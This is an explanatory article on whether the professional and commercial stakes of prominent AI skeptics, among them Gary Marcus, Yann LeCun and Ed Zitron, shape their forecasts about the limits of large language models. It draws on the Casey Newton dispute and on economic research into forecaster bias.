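# Professional and Commercial Incentives of Prominent AI Skeptics

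## Who are the prominent AI skeptics, and what are they accused of?

AI skeptics are researchers and commentators who publicly predict that current AI methods will stall, meet hard limits or fail commercially. They mainly criticize large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and write by predicting the next word. Since ChatGPT came out in 2022, several skeptics have become regular voices in newspapers, podcasts and television. Some also run companies that pursue a competing kind of AI, or sell books and newsletters that are largely about their doubts about the industry. Critics have suggested that this skepticism serves the skeptics' own interests. Skeptics reply that they have lost a good deal by voicing it, and that the executives who promise superhuman machines have far more money at stake in what the public believes.

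### Forecasts, stakes and conflicts of interest

A stall forecast is a prediction that AI capabilities will stop improving, or improve much more slowly, within a stated or implied time. The technology columnist Ed Zitron made one in the summer of 2024, when he wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked", as quoted by Kelsey Piper in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026). A limit forecast is a prediction that a particular method, such as the LLM, cannot reach a given ability however much data and computing power developers add. A stall forecast can be proved wrong within a year or two. A limit forecast is harder to test, because when a system does reach the ability, its makers have usually changed more than its size, and people then argue about whether it is still just an LLM.

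Forecasts about company finances need separate treatment, because AI could keep improving while its investors lose their money. Piper compares AI to the dot-com boom, when the internet grew as big as its promoters had imagined but Pets.com still went under. Warnings of harm are also a separate matter, and two of the best-known skeptics disagree about them. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares LeCun's low opinion of LLMs but advocates outside control in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A month later, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) listed phishing, disinformation, deepfake pornography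 and surveillance among the harms already under way.

A stake is any money, funding, audience or standing that a forecaster gains or loses depending on what other people believe or on what happens. Nearly everyone who writes about AI for a living has one. A conflict of interest is narrower. It arises when somebody with a stake also owes others an impartial judgement, whether or not the stake affects that judgement. The journalist Casey Newton declared one at the top of the 2026 Platformer column *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*: "My fiancé works at Anthropic." Readers learn from this that Newton has a tie to the company that makes the Claude models, but not whether the tie affected the column.

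### Three positions

*The AI Skeptics* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, sorts skeptics into three rough but useful groups: those who think the industry has taken the wrong path, those who think it is a grift, and those who think AI is a normal technology that institutions will absorb slowly.

Marcus is the best-known holder of the wrong-path view. He is a professor emeritus at New York University and sold a machine learning company to Uber in 2016. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* (2024), he writes that he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities, "just not soon". He thinks that the field spent its money on the hypothesis that scaling LLMs would be enough, that the hypothesis failed, and that progress now needs new ideas. He wants hybrid systems in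 which an LLM is one tool among several, and for decades he has promoted neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. His company AMI Labs builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves and to predict what an action will do. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that they do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most information about the real world is much less predictable than language. As evidence, he said that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere (凤凰网, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).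 Given his concession about programming and mathematics, better scores in those fields do not count against his forecast as he now states it, but a household robot that ran on a scaled-up LLM would.

Zitron has written, "I do not think this is a real industry," in a line Longreads (2025) reproduces from a WIRED profile, and he believes it would "evaporate" if venture capitalists stopped funding it. Piper, who read several hundred thousand words of his work, found that his case had shifted. In 2024 and 2025 he argued mainly that businesses were not using AI and that it earned too little. By 2026 he was alleging fraud, including a bet, for which he said he had no proof, that OpenAI counts free usage as revenue. She calls this radical skepticism and contrasts it with a principled kind that would target the weakest parts of the companies' case. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*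 takes up her criticism and denies him the label in its title. He still fits the definition above because he forecasts commercial failure.

The linguist Emily Bender and the former Google researcher Alex Hanna also treat the industry as a con, but their objection starts with the word "intelligence". In *The AI Con*, they argue that nothing about these products is inherently intelligent and prefer to call them "synthetic text extrusion machines", a term used approvingly in a Mail & Guardian column. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), Benjamin Riley, an educator who counts himself a skeptic, still places Bender among scholars who regard AI, and the companies promoting it, as powerful and dangerous.

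Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who wrote *AI Snake Oil* and the paper "AI as Normal Technology", hold the mildest position. They regard AI as powerful and often useful, expect organisations to adopt it slowly, and worry most about systems that predict people's futures, such as who is likely to commit a crime. Narayanan's doubts tend to be specific. When AI companies released tools that write long research reports, he said people were "wowed by the 'report' format" and underestimated how hard it is to check ten pages of facts (quoted in Read, *The AI backlash backlash*, 2025). By a strict definition, Narayanan and Kapoor barely qualify as skeptics, because adoption can be slow even if technical progress is fast.

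### The Newton dispute

The motives of AI skeptics became a public question in December 2024, when the newsletter Platformer published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. Newton, who runs Platformer and co-hosts the podcast *Hard Fork*, had just attended the Curve, a conference in Berkeley for AI engineers, safety researchers, academics and people from government. He was struck by how far critics who work on AI or study it differed from critics who post about it from outside. He wrote that the outsiders believe AI "is fake and sucks" while the insiders believe it "is real and dangerous", and he sided with the insiders.

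By "real" he meant a genuine innovation likely to sustain a large and profitable industry. He pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, to the quarter-trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the following year, and to a file of examples he kept, among them a bank that had halved its customers' losses to scams. Then he set out the opposing argument step by step:

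1. LLMs predict text and do not understand concepts as people do, so they cannot become superintelligent.
2. Adding data, size and computing power has begun to bring diminishing returns.
3. These limits come from the approach itself and are permanent.
4. Silicon Valley will therefore probably never recoup its investment.

Newton also wrote that skeptics believe superintelligence is a long way off, if it comes at all, and that LLMs will soon collapse as the market for NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, had. He thought they rarely state this conclusion. The argument moves from a forecast that LLMs have limits to a forecast that progress will stall, and then to a forecast about finances, and someone could accept the first while rejecting the last. Newton wrote that he had "come to associate" the view with Marcus. He conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but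 held that Marcus's arguments lend academic credentials to people who do.

Newton's accusation about motive is in the word "comforts". He claimed that disbelief is pleasant, that it is "fun" to call AI fake, and that people who do so console themselves with the thought that it will all be gone in a few months. He did not claim that Marcus doubts AI for money, and he offered no evidence about anyone's state of mind. His better evidence was that Marcus had mocked GPT-2 for its arithmetic and GPT-3 for its everyday reasoning, and that GPT-4 then got Marcus's prompts right. Marcus answered by email that developers train models on the exact examples critics publish, and that the models still fail on slight variations. He added that "babies double in size every month or two until they don't," meaning that rapid improvement may not continue.

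Marcus published a longer reply the next day. He wrote that AI is real, that LLMs in particular are "wildly overrated", and that they are already dangerous because an unreliable system can still produce propaganda or help to aim a weapon. Newton had assumed that a stupid AI must be harmless. Marcus also agreed with Newton that governments should prepare now if there is even a 5 percent chance that Marcus is wrong about diminishing returns, a position that fits neither side of the two-camp scheme. As for fun, he described ridicule from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and LeCun, and hate mail from their followers, and said he writes what he believes "often at great personal cost". He dates his public criticism of neural networks to 1992. That date supports his defence better than the ridicule does, since rewards that appeared after ChatGPT cannot have produced a view he held thirty years earlier. They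 could still have hardened it, and Marcus did not claim to be immune. In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he told readers not to take his word for it because "obviously I have a horse in the race".

In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, argued that the slogan missed what skeptics fear. He distinguished two ways a new technology can go wrong. It can work as intended but have unexpected effects once it spreads, which is the danger Newton had in mind. Or institutions can come to depend on it while its flaws remain. His example was ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector that police departments bought for millions of dollars and that, by his account, never became accurate enough to rely on. He granted that skeptics had kept finding new things AI could not do and had been slow to admit its progress. But the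 industry's forecasts had failed too, and those forecasts help raise money, so Karpf gives less leeway to wrong predictions from people with more power.

Edward Ongweso Jr., a technology writer, was angrier. In *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, Ongweso (2024) argued that the real-or-fake framework ignores finances, harms and technical detail "in favor of press releases and product launches". He also raised the question of motive, remarking that Newton's method might suit somebody "angling a job at a company's PR shop". He gave no more evidence for this insult than Newton had given for the comforts.

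Riley responded by going through the field name by name. Willison, in a link post also headed *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, counted at least nine groups in Riley's list: cognitive scientists; neuroscientists and linguists; critics of AI art and literature; teachers; scholars of technology and oppression; the "neo-Luddite wing"; the Princeton school of Narayanan and Kapoor; technical explainers; and Marcus, who fits several groups and has his own entry. Eight of the nine either do not claim that AI is fake or flatly reject the idea. The exception is the neo-Luddite wing, where Riley put Zitron and writers at the site Pivot to AI. He reported that these were the only other names Newton could offer when pressed. Riley calls Marcus a friend, so he is not neutral, but anyone can check his list against what the people on it have written. Max Read, who had less invested in the quarrel,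 likewise found Newton's targets "somewhat vague", though he recognised the mood Newton described and often found it annoying too.

In a follow-up for paying subscribers, Newton still considered the framing fair, Karpf reports. He also cited his reporting on deepfakes as proof that he does not overlook present harms, according to Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*. That reply otherwise accuses technology journalists of favouring the industry they cover.

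### Incentive, influence and error

Other accusers have been blunter about money, and they tend to conflate three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that a skeptic has an incentive, that the incentive changed the forecast, and that the forecast is wrong.

Public records can often establish an incentive. In June 2026, LeCun warned that AI labs face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise their prices. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, added, "He's also selling the alternative." Nobody disputes that he is, but the headline doesn't establish whether he would have said anything different if he had nothing to sell.

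Showing that an incentive changed a forecast requires a comparison, for instance with what the same person predicted before acquiring the stake, or with what similar people who never had one predict. Accusers usually do not make this comparison. In *Anti-AI hyperbole*, Belshaw observed that Zitron heads a technology PR firm, "so it's no surprise" that he tries to pop the AI bubble. But a publicist for technology companies might just as easily profit from praising AI, so the job title alone does not show which view the incentive favors. Zitron answers in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (2025) that he does nothing for clicks, holds no stocks or short positions, and has attacked what he considers bubbles since 2021. If true, this rules out the suspicion that he is betting on a crash, but he still has a stake in the audience for his newsletter and podcast.

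Most of Piper's case against Zitron is that he has been wrong, and she compares his claims from 2024 with later figures for cost, use and revenue. She makes a stronger accusation when she writes that treating the uses of AI as a mystery is, at some point, "just lying to your audience", because a lie requires the speaker to know better. When the radio programme *On the Media* asked Zitron how he could be so sure of a collapse, he said, "I feel it in my soul." That is poor support for a forecast, but it sounds more like conviction than deceit. Neither a forecaster's sincerity nor a financial interest determines whether the forecast is right. In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, May suspects motivated reasoning among intellectuals critical of AI, but accepts that this suspicion refutes none of their arguments. He points out that many of them are also experts on the institutions they think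 AI is damaging, so their position might sharpen their judgement as easily as distort it.

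## How could an incentive change what a forecaster says?

Suppose that predicting a stall in AI brings a commentator readers, speaking fees or investors. That reward could shape what the public hears in four ways, which all look the same from outside. The commentator might predict a stall without believing it, or might come to believe it because of the reward. They might have held the view all along and gone into the work because of it. Or an audience might choose them over commentators with other opinions because they hold that view.

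### Four routes from reward to forecast

When people call somebody a grifter, they usually have misreporting in mind, where the forecaster thinks one thing and publishes another. At least in principle, the published forecast then differs from what the forecaster would tell a friend or bet on.

With motivated belief, forecasters believe what they say. Someone who has founded a company on an idea, or whose readers all agree with it, may examine the evidence against it harder than the evidence for it and end up sincerely convinced. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from misreporting. The economist Takatoshi Ito found in 1990 that exchange-rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. He called this "wishful expectations" and left open whether the forecasters were deceiving their readers or themselves.

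With selection, nobody's mind changes. People who already hold a view move into the jobs that reward it, so the view and the reward turn up together. Finance offers a likely case. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, cite a finding by Hong and Kubik that stock analysts with a history of optimism had more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues. If brokerages promote optimists, their senior ranks will fill with optimists even if none of them ever shaded a forecast. (An ambitious analyst who notices the pattern does have a reason to start.)

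Audience filtering affects which forecasters get heard. If fifty of a thousand researchers expect AI progress to stall, and a television producer books one guest from each side, the profession will look evenly divided to viewers. This kind of selection may partly explain the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that famous experts forecast worse than obscure ones. A survey of the whole field would reveal the filtering, but a study of a single guest's record would not.

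The routes differ most in what should happen when a reward appears or goes away.

| Route | Private forecast | When the reward appears | When the reward goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | Differs from the public one | The public forecast moves and the private one stays put | The public forecast moves back |
| Motivated belief | Matches the public one | Both drift towards the view that pays | Both may stay where they are |
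| Selection | Matches the public one | People who already held the view take up the work | They leave for other work and keep the view |
| Audience filtering | Matches the public one | People who already held the view get more invitations | They go on saying it to fewer listeners |

Selection or audience filtering would produce a long record of the same opinion, such as the criticism of neural networks that Marcus dates to 1992. The routes can also combine, as when someone enters a role sincerely and then stands to lose something by reconsidering.

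### Ten forecasters and one prize

Much of the economic theory is about misreporting, which can arise even among forecasters who share the same beliefs. In a simple game, ten forecasters all believe there is a 0.8 probability that AI progress will continue. Each must publicly say "continue" or "stall", and those who are right share a prize of 100.

| Saying "continue" | Saying "stall" | Expected payoff for "continue" | Expected payoff for "stall" |
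|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 80 ÷ 9 ≈ 8.9 | 20 ÷ 1 = 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 80 ÷ 8 = 10 | 20 ÷ 2 = 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 80 ÷ 7 ≈ 11.4 | 20 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 |

If all ten forecasters say "continue", each expects a payoff of 8, but one who switches to "stall" expects 20. A second can then raise their expected payoff from 8.9 to 10 by switching too. A third would drop from 10 to 6.7, so no one else switches. Two people now forecast a stall that they think is unlikely, and neither would gain by saying what they believe.

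Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, worked out the general case for economists who forecast a number, such as next year's growth. They assume that every forecaster knows the true odds of each outcome and also knows what the others are forecasting. An employer docks pay for inaccuracy, in proportion to the square of the error, and adds a bonus for publicity, which the forecasters who named the exact figure share equally. The expected wage from forecasting x is then

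E[w(x)] = w* − s(μ − x)² + bP · f(x)/n(x)

Here w* is base pay, μ is the average of the possible outcomes, f(x) is the probability of x, n(x) is the number of people forecasting it, and P is the value of the publicity. The weights s and b measure how much the employer cares about accuracy and publicity.

When only accuracy counts (b = 0), everyone forecasts μ. When only publicity counts (s = 0), forecasters keep moving to the outcome with the highest ratio of probability to competitors until the ratio is the same everywhere, which happens when n(x) = N · f(x), where N is the total number of forecasters. With ten forecasters and a 0.2 chance of a stall, the formula gives the two dissenters in the table. When both count, more weight on accuracy pulls forecasts towards the middle. A fine for being wrong has the same effect in the ten-forecaster game. With a fine of 10, only one person says "stall",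 and with a fine above 20, nobody does.

A group's forecasts can together show what its members believe even when some of them misreport their own views. Eight out of ten forecasters say "continue", and all ten privately put its probability at 80%. Someone who counts the forecasts therefore learns what the group believes, while someone who follows a dissenter gets a forecast the dissenter does not believe. Laster and colleagues (1999) replaced the employers in their draft with customers in the published version. Occasional users of forecasts make dissent profitable because they go to whoever did best last time, while heavy users watch performance closely.

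To test the theory, Laster and colleagues studied 1,197 forecasts of American growth by 129 firms, published in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. They reasoned that industrial corporations want accurate forecasts for their own planning, while independent consultants need publicity. On average, industrial corporations' forecasts were 0.37 percentage points from the consensus, and independents' were 0.82 points away. The type of employer explained about a tenth of the variation in distance from the consensus but less than a hundredth of the variation in direction, so the independents' forecasts fell on both sides of it. The independents also made the largest errors. They could have done better by copying the consensus, which over the whole period was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records.

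The pattern fits the model, but it fits selection nearly as well. An economist with unusual opinions may be uncomfortable at a bank and open a consultancy. Comparing types of firm does not distinguish that economist from one who adopted unusual opinions to win clients.

### When attention comes at once

In the ten-forecaster game, nobody collects anything until the truth is known, but commentators usually get their readers and invitations on the day they speak. Suppose instead that editors hand out 100 units of attention as soon as the forecasts appear, half to each side of the argument, and each side divides its half equally. Five people will now say "continue" and five will say "stall". The probability of 0.8 no longer affects their choices. Five people would still predict a stall even if its chance were only one in a hundred. Under the original rules nobody would, because a lone dissenter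 would expect 1 unit, compared with 9.9 for staying with the others.

Real rewards probably combine both kinds. If editors give out their 100 at once and the prize of 100 for being right comes later, the group settles at seven in the majority and three dissenters. The number of dissenters then depends partly on the evidence and partly on how much editors like a balanced panel.

Laster and colleagues call this possibility the "Rolodex hypothesis", after the card index in which journalists used to keep their contacts. A reporter who wants a pessimist calls the one on file, however last year's prediction turned out. Being extreme is enough under this hypothesis, whereas in their own model a dissenter has to be right at least occasionally. If the hypothesis holds, the same people should be extreme in the same direction year after year. They also note that the business press has good reasons to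 celebrate the best forecaster and few to embarrass the worst, so forecasters lose little by being wrong.

Forecasters who get attention as soon as they publish also have less reason to name a date. They would need one if they were rewarded only for being right, because their forecast would have to be able to come true by a certain day. Not every undated forecast is suspicious, though, since a person can have good reasons to think a method has a limit without knowing when anyone will reach it.

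### A reputation for skill

Wanting to look skilful can also lead a forecaster to move their forecast closer to what others expect. In the main model of *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), the public shares some information about an uncertain quantity, and each forecaster also has a private clue, which is more accurate for more skilful forecasters. Customers later see the outcome and use it to judge how accurate each forecaster's clue was.

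Suppose everyone expects growth of 2 percent, but one forecaster's own research points to 4. She trusts the common view and her research equally, so her honest forecast is 3. Customers who think she is honest will infer from a forecast of 3 that her research pointed to 4. But she expects growth to be closer to 3, so she would look more skilful if they believed her research had pointed to 3. To give that impression, she publishes 2.5. In general, if an honest forecaster would give private information a weight of h, one who wants to impress trusting customers gives it a weight of h², which in this example is a quarter instead of a half.

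A forecaster's wish to look skilled can make her forecasts less useful. Customers who understand her motive will stop trusting the precision of her numbers. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that she then cannot convey everything she knows in any equilibrium. In the simplest equilibrium, she can credibly report only "high" or "low".

They also analyse a winner-take-all contest, in which the prize goes to whoever comes closest. The same forecaster would publish about 3.24, giving her research a weight of 0.62. Moving slightly beyond her honest forecast barely reduces her chance of winning, and fewer rivals would share the prize if she won.

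These results depend on two assumptions that matter for arguments about AI. The reputation model assumes that forecasters do not know how skilful they are. If they do know, they can use bold forecasts to signal skill, and the incentive to stay close to the consensus weakens or reverses. The models also assume that forecasters do not benefit from what listeners do with the forecast. A skeptic raising money for an alternative to LLMs does benefit, as does the head of an AI lab raising money for a bigger LLM. Marinovic and colleagues extend the theory to such forecasters, whom they call partisans. Partisan incentives push forecasts in one direction instead of scattering them, and the push is stronger where public information is poor. Public information is usually poorer about the ultimate limits of a technology than about next year's growth, so an interested party can slant a forecast about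 those limits further.

Marinovic and colleagues also tried to measure whether caution or showmanship had more influence on American economists. Using growth forecasts that *Business Week* printed for 1972 to 2004, they estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, when an honest forecaster would have given it 0.13. That is exaggeration, as in the contest. But the researchers acknowledge that simple overconfidence, which is a mistake about one's own knowledge rather than a strategy, would produce the same result.

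Anonymous surveys might have distinguished between the two explanations. An unnamed forecaster has little to gain from showing off, so if publicity drives the scatter, anonymous forecasts should be less scattered than signed ones. Marinovic and colleagues found that they were more scattered. This counts against the publicity theory, though perhaps less than it seems, since people in the industry told them that forecasters often send the same number to both kinds of survey.

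Later work has not settled the matter. In *Biased surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev tested directly for strategic reporting and found that forecasters give too little weight to the previous consensus, as they would if they wanted to stand out from it. In *Forecaster Misbehavior*, Broer and Kohlhas found that forecasters overreact to public as well as private information. Of the two models they compared, only overconfidence could explain a large overreaction to public news. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* offers another explanation, that mistakes in one direction may do more harm than mistakes in the other. An adviser whose clients would suffer more from an unexpected crash than from a false alarm might sensibly lean towards pessimism without seeking publicity or holding a false belief.

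### Bold early, stubborn later

The models so far treat each forecast separately, but prominent commentators have a record of earlier forecasts. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, consider a manager who makes a series of investment decisions about one project and wants to appear quick to learn. Talented managers receive better information and so have reason to act on it more decisively. A manager who wants to seem talented therefore overreacts to new information at first. Later, the manager sticks to the old plan even when new evidence is good, because a sharp change would suggest that the early information was poor.

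Prendergast and Stole compare this stubbornness with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when evidence goes against a choice they have made. A manager who privately knows a decision was wrong would behave the same way as one who has convinced themselves it was right, so stubbornness alone cannot show whether a manager is misreporting their beliefs or holds a motivated belief.

In their model, as Ottaviani and Sørensen explain, observers judge the manager by decisions alone and never learn the true state of affairs. The model therefore describes growth forecasting poorly, since the government publishes the answer every year. It suits a forecast about the limits of LLMs much better, because no agency will announce whether LLMs can reach general intelligence, and a commentator may face the same question for decades. Under this model, we would expect a commentator to make a confident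 early statement and then revise it only slightly, whether the statement was that LLMs are a dead end or that superhuman AI was three years away. But if able people's information improves faster than other people's, the audience can take a revised forecast as a sign of ability, and the commentator has less reason to resist revising.

### Do forecasters become more extreme with age?

The economist Owen Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, realized that forecasters' age could help test whether concern for reputation affects their forecasts. If forecasters cared only about accuracy, their distance from the consensus should not depend on how long they had been in the business, but if they cared about reputation, experience could make them bolder or more cautious.

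According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), Lamont studied year-end forecasts of unemployment, national output and consumer prices in *Business Week* from 1971 to 1992. The forecasts came from 118 economists and 15 econometric models. Forecasters moved away from the consensus as they aged. Each additional ten years of experience was associated with output growth forecasts 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus, a fair amount when growth is often only 2 or 3 percent. Lamont's published paper, *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), concludes that older and more established forecasters are also markedly less accurate.

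This is the opposite of the pattern in Prendergast and Stole's title, in which the young are impetuous and the old are cautious. It does not refute their model, because the manager in the model faces one unchanging problem, while *Business Week* asked about a new year each time. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that beginners are cautious because they do not yet know how good they are, and that veterans who think they know can risk being bold.

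Age may not have been the cause. The University of Chicago Magazine reports that forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, while forecasts became much more scattered among 11 people who founded consultancies bearing their own names. "When you own your own firm, you just want publicity more," Lamont told the magazine. Accusations against AI skeptics usually lack a comparison of what people forecast before and after they acquired a stake. This evidence comes closer to that comparison than anything in the *Blue Chip* data. But it covers only 11 people, and an economist who is already drifting away from the consensus has an extra reason to leave a conventional employer.

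Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got results that contradict Lamont's. Stark thought a difference in method between the two surveys could explain the conflict. One difference is that the Philadelphia survey does not print names. If that is the reason, forecasters grow bolder with experience only when readers can identify them, which would suggest that they misreport their beliefs rather than change them.

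### Contrarian to whom?

In the publicity models, forecasters gain publicity by departing from the consensus in either direction. Suppose the ten forecasters face three possible outcomes instead of two: a stall with probability 0.1, steady progress with probability 0.8, and a sudden leap to superhuman machines with probability 0.1. If only publicity counts, one will predict the stall and one the leap, though all ten expect steady progress. Anyone who attributes a skeptic's boldness to the rewards for standing out has to apply the same explanation to people who predict superintelligence next year.

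A growth forecaster can look up the consensus in a newsletter, but a commentator on AI has to choose whose consensus to depart from. A speaker who predicted a permanent stall would have stood out at the Berkeley conference that Newton attended. A subscriber to a newsletter about the AI bubble would stand out for thinking that OpenAI will make money.

The reputation model is more relevant to a writer who depends on those subscribers. In that model, the writer has an incentive to agree with what the people judging them already believe. Commentators worry about a similar effect called audience capture, in which a writer's views drift towards what the audience wants to hear. A skeptic who appears on television and also sells a newsletter may get both rewards from a single forecast, because it surprises the viewers and reassures the subscribers. An enthusiast with a newsletter for AI investors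 can do the same when the general public is doubtful about AI.

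## Does a career in a rival research programme favour forecasts of limits?

A researcher who thinks large language models have limits may also be working on a successor to them. Such a person can gain more from forecasting limits than a newsletter writer can, because the forecast may attract investors, grants and students as well as readers, and it bears on whether decades of their own work will matter. LeCun and Marcus are in this position, as are Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and François Chollet, who wrote Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks. All four have founded companies. It is public when they founded the companies and when they voiced their doubts, so anyone can check which came first.

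### LeCun and AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 after about twelve years. Less than a month after announcing his departure, he was in talks to raise money for AMI Labs at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion (Smith, 2025). In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The round valued AMI at $3.5 billion before the new money and about $4.5 billion after it, so the new investors bought a little under a quarter of the company.

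In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described AMI as having no product and roughly a dozen staff, so nearly all of its valuation rested on investors' expectations. LeCun is executive chairman and keeps his professorship at New York University, while Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health-AI company Nabla, runs AMI day to day. The valuation does not show how much of the company LeCun owns.

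AMI builds on the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022. Given a video of a car approaching a junction on a windy day, a model that generates video has to predict every pixel of the next frame, including the leaves, though nobody can predict how they will flutter. A JEPA system instead turns each frame into a compact list of numbers and predicts the next list. In training, it can learn to leave out the leaves and keep the car. The training has to prevent the system from giving every frame the same list, which would make its predictions perfect but useless. If this works, a machine can compare the likely results of several actions before it takes one.

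In January 2026 LeCun told *MIT Technology Review* that the belief that scaling up LLMs will produce human-level intelligence is "simply false", as Tech Times recounts. In July he argued on stage in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, Dina reports. In lectures he has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the eyes send the brain some 2 megabytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is roughly as much data as a large LLM's training text, which nobody could read in a lifetime. One objection is that children born blind also grow up intelligent, on far less visual data. LeCun's comparison makes it plausible that text leaves a lot out, but it does not establish that a machine can't get the missing part some other way, for instance by training an LLM on video as well.

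AMI could succeed even if LLMs do too, since a factory could run its machines with a world model and write its reports with an LLM. But investors would have less reason to fund a separate approach if they expected LLMs to learn to run the machines as well, so a forecast that LLMs will not master the physical world directly supports AMI's valuation. A forecast about programming or mathematics has little effect on that valuation, so LeCun's concession in Seoul did AMI little harm. The concession was also correct, so nobody could tell from the statement alone whether he made it because it was accurate or because it was convenient.

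Some of the evidence from his own side is less convenient. In late May 2026 LeCun's research circle posted two preprints, one with a formal proof about JEPA and the other with a benchmark on which current world models turned out to be brittle. Somebody who only wanted to advertise world models had little reason to publish the second. (A cynic could reply that a finding that today's models fall short is also a case for more funding.)

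LeCun also has interests beyond the technology. In June he told CNBC that Elon Musk's company xAI was "kind of a failure" and that Musk now found it very hard to hire top AI talent, according to Constantin. AMI presumably wants to hire some of the same people. In July a new venture firm, Extelligence Invest, named LeCun as a non-managing partner. Dina (2026), in *Yann LeCun's VC fund Extelligence collapses in hours*, reports that he withdrew and the firm scrapped the fund within about eight hours, over undisclosed "exclusive relationships" with other funds. Extelligence had planned to invest in areas such as longevity and new forms of transport, so it would have given him little extra reason to talk down LLMs even if it had survived.

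LeCun himself treats other people's interests as relevant. He told *Fortune* in October that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, explains that LeCun meant effective altruism, a movement that has devoted much attention to the risks of AI. He also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded", which accuses Amodei of motivated belief rather than lying. Amodei has denied being an effective altruist. By LeCun's standard, his own $3.5 billion company would also count as an agenda.

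### Marcus, Brooks and Chollet

Marcus's alternative, neurosymbolic AI, combines neural networks with symbolic programs. The neural network handles tasks that are hard to write down as rules, such as recognising a face or guessing which step in a proof might be worth trying. The symbolic program handles tasks that suit rules, such as arithmetic or checking that each step follows from the last. Marcus forecasts that LLMs without a symbolic component will keep making things up and failing on unfamiliar problems, whatever their size.

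Marcus has founded two companies. Geometric Intelligence, which he sold to Uber, tried to build systems that learn from less data than deep learning usually needs. In 2019 he founded Robust.AI with Brooks and others. It makes robotic carts for warehouses and would probably gain little if the public lost faith in chatbots. Marcus's reputation is probably the bigger stake. He has argued throughout his career that intelligence needs explicit symbols, and he would be vindicated if other researchers came to agree.

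That stake also affects what Marcus counts as success. Many current LLM systems call on a calculator or run code they have written. A developer can call this an improvement in LLMs, while Marcus can call it the symbolic machinery he said LLMs would need. In July 2025 he published a post titled "How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI", about models from OpenAI and xAI. He has a point, since running code is symbol manipulation by any ordinary definition. But if LLMs that use such tools count as support for his view, very little that the labs could build would count against it.

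Brooks has a more specific commercial interest. In September 2025 he published an essay arguing that today's humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands with human dexterity, despite billions of dollars of investment. Robust.AI's carts run on wheels, so a warehouse owner who believes Brooks has a reason to buy one now instead of waiting for a humanoid. But the forecast may have led to the product, since a roboticist who expected humanoids to disappoint would naturally build something on wheels.

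Chollet works on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains a few examples. His test of machine intelligence, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), illustrates how this differs from an LLM's usual approach. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with red", and apply it to a new grid. A program synthesiser tries combinations of simple operations until one fits all the pairs. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so Chollet wants neural networks to suggest promising ones.

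Chollet argued for years that LLMs mainly apply patterns from their training data and that making them bigger would not teach them to handle real novelty, though he has since revised his view of the newer reasoning models. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, which offers money for solving Chollet's ARC puzzles. In 2025 they announced Ndea, a laboratory for program synthesis. Ndea gives Chollet the same kind of interest that AMI gives LeCun. The effect of the prize is less clear, because a benchmark gets attention both when models fail it and when one passes. Chollet's most widely used creation, Keras, is a tool for building neural networks, which gave him some stake in the method he was criticising.

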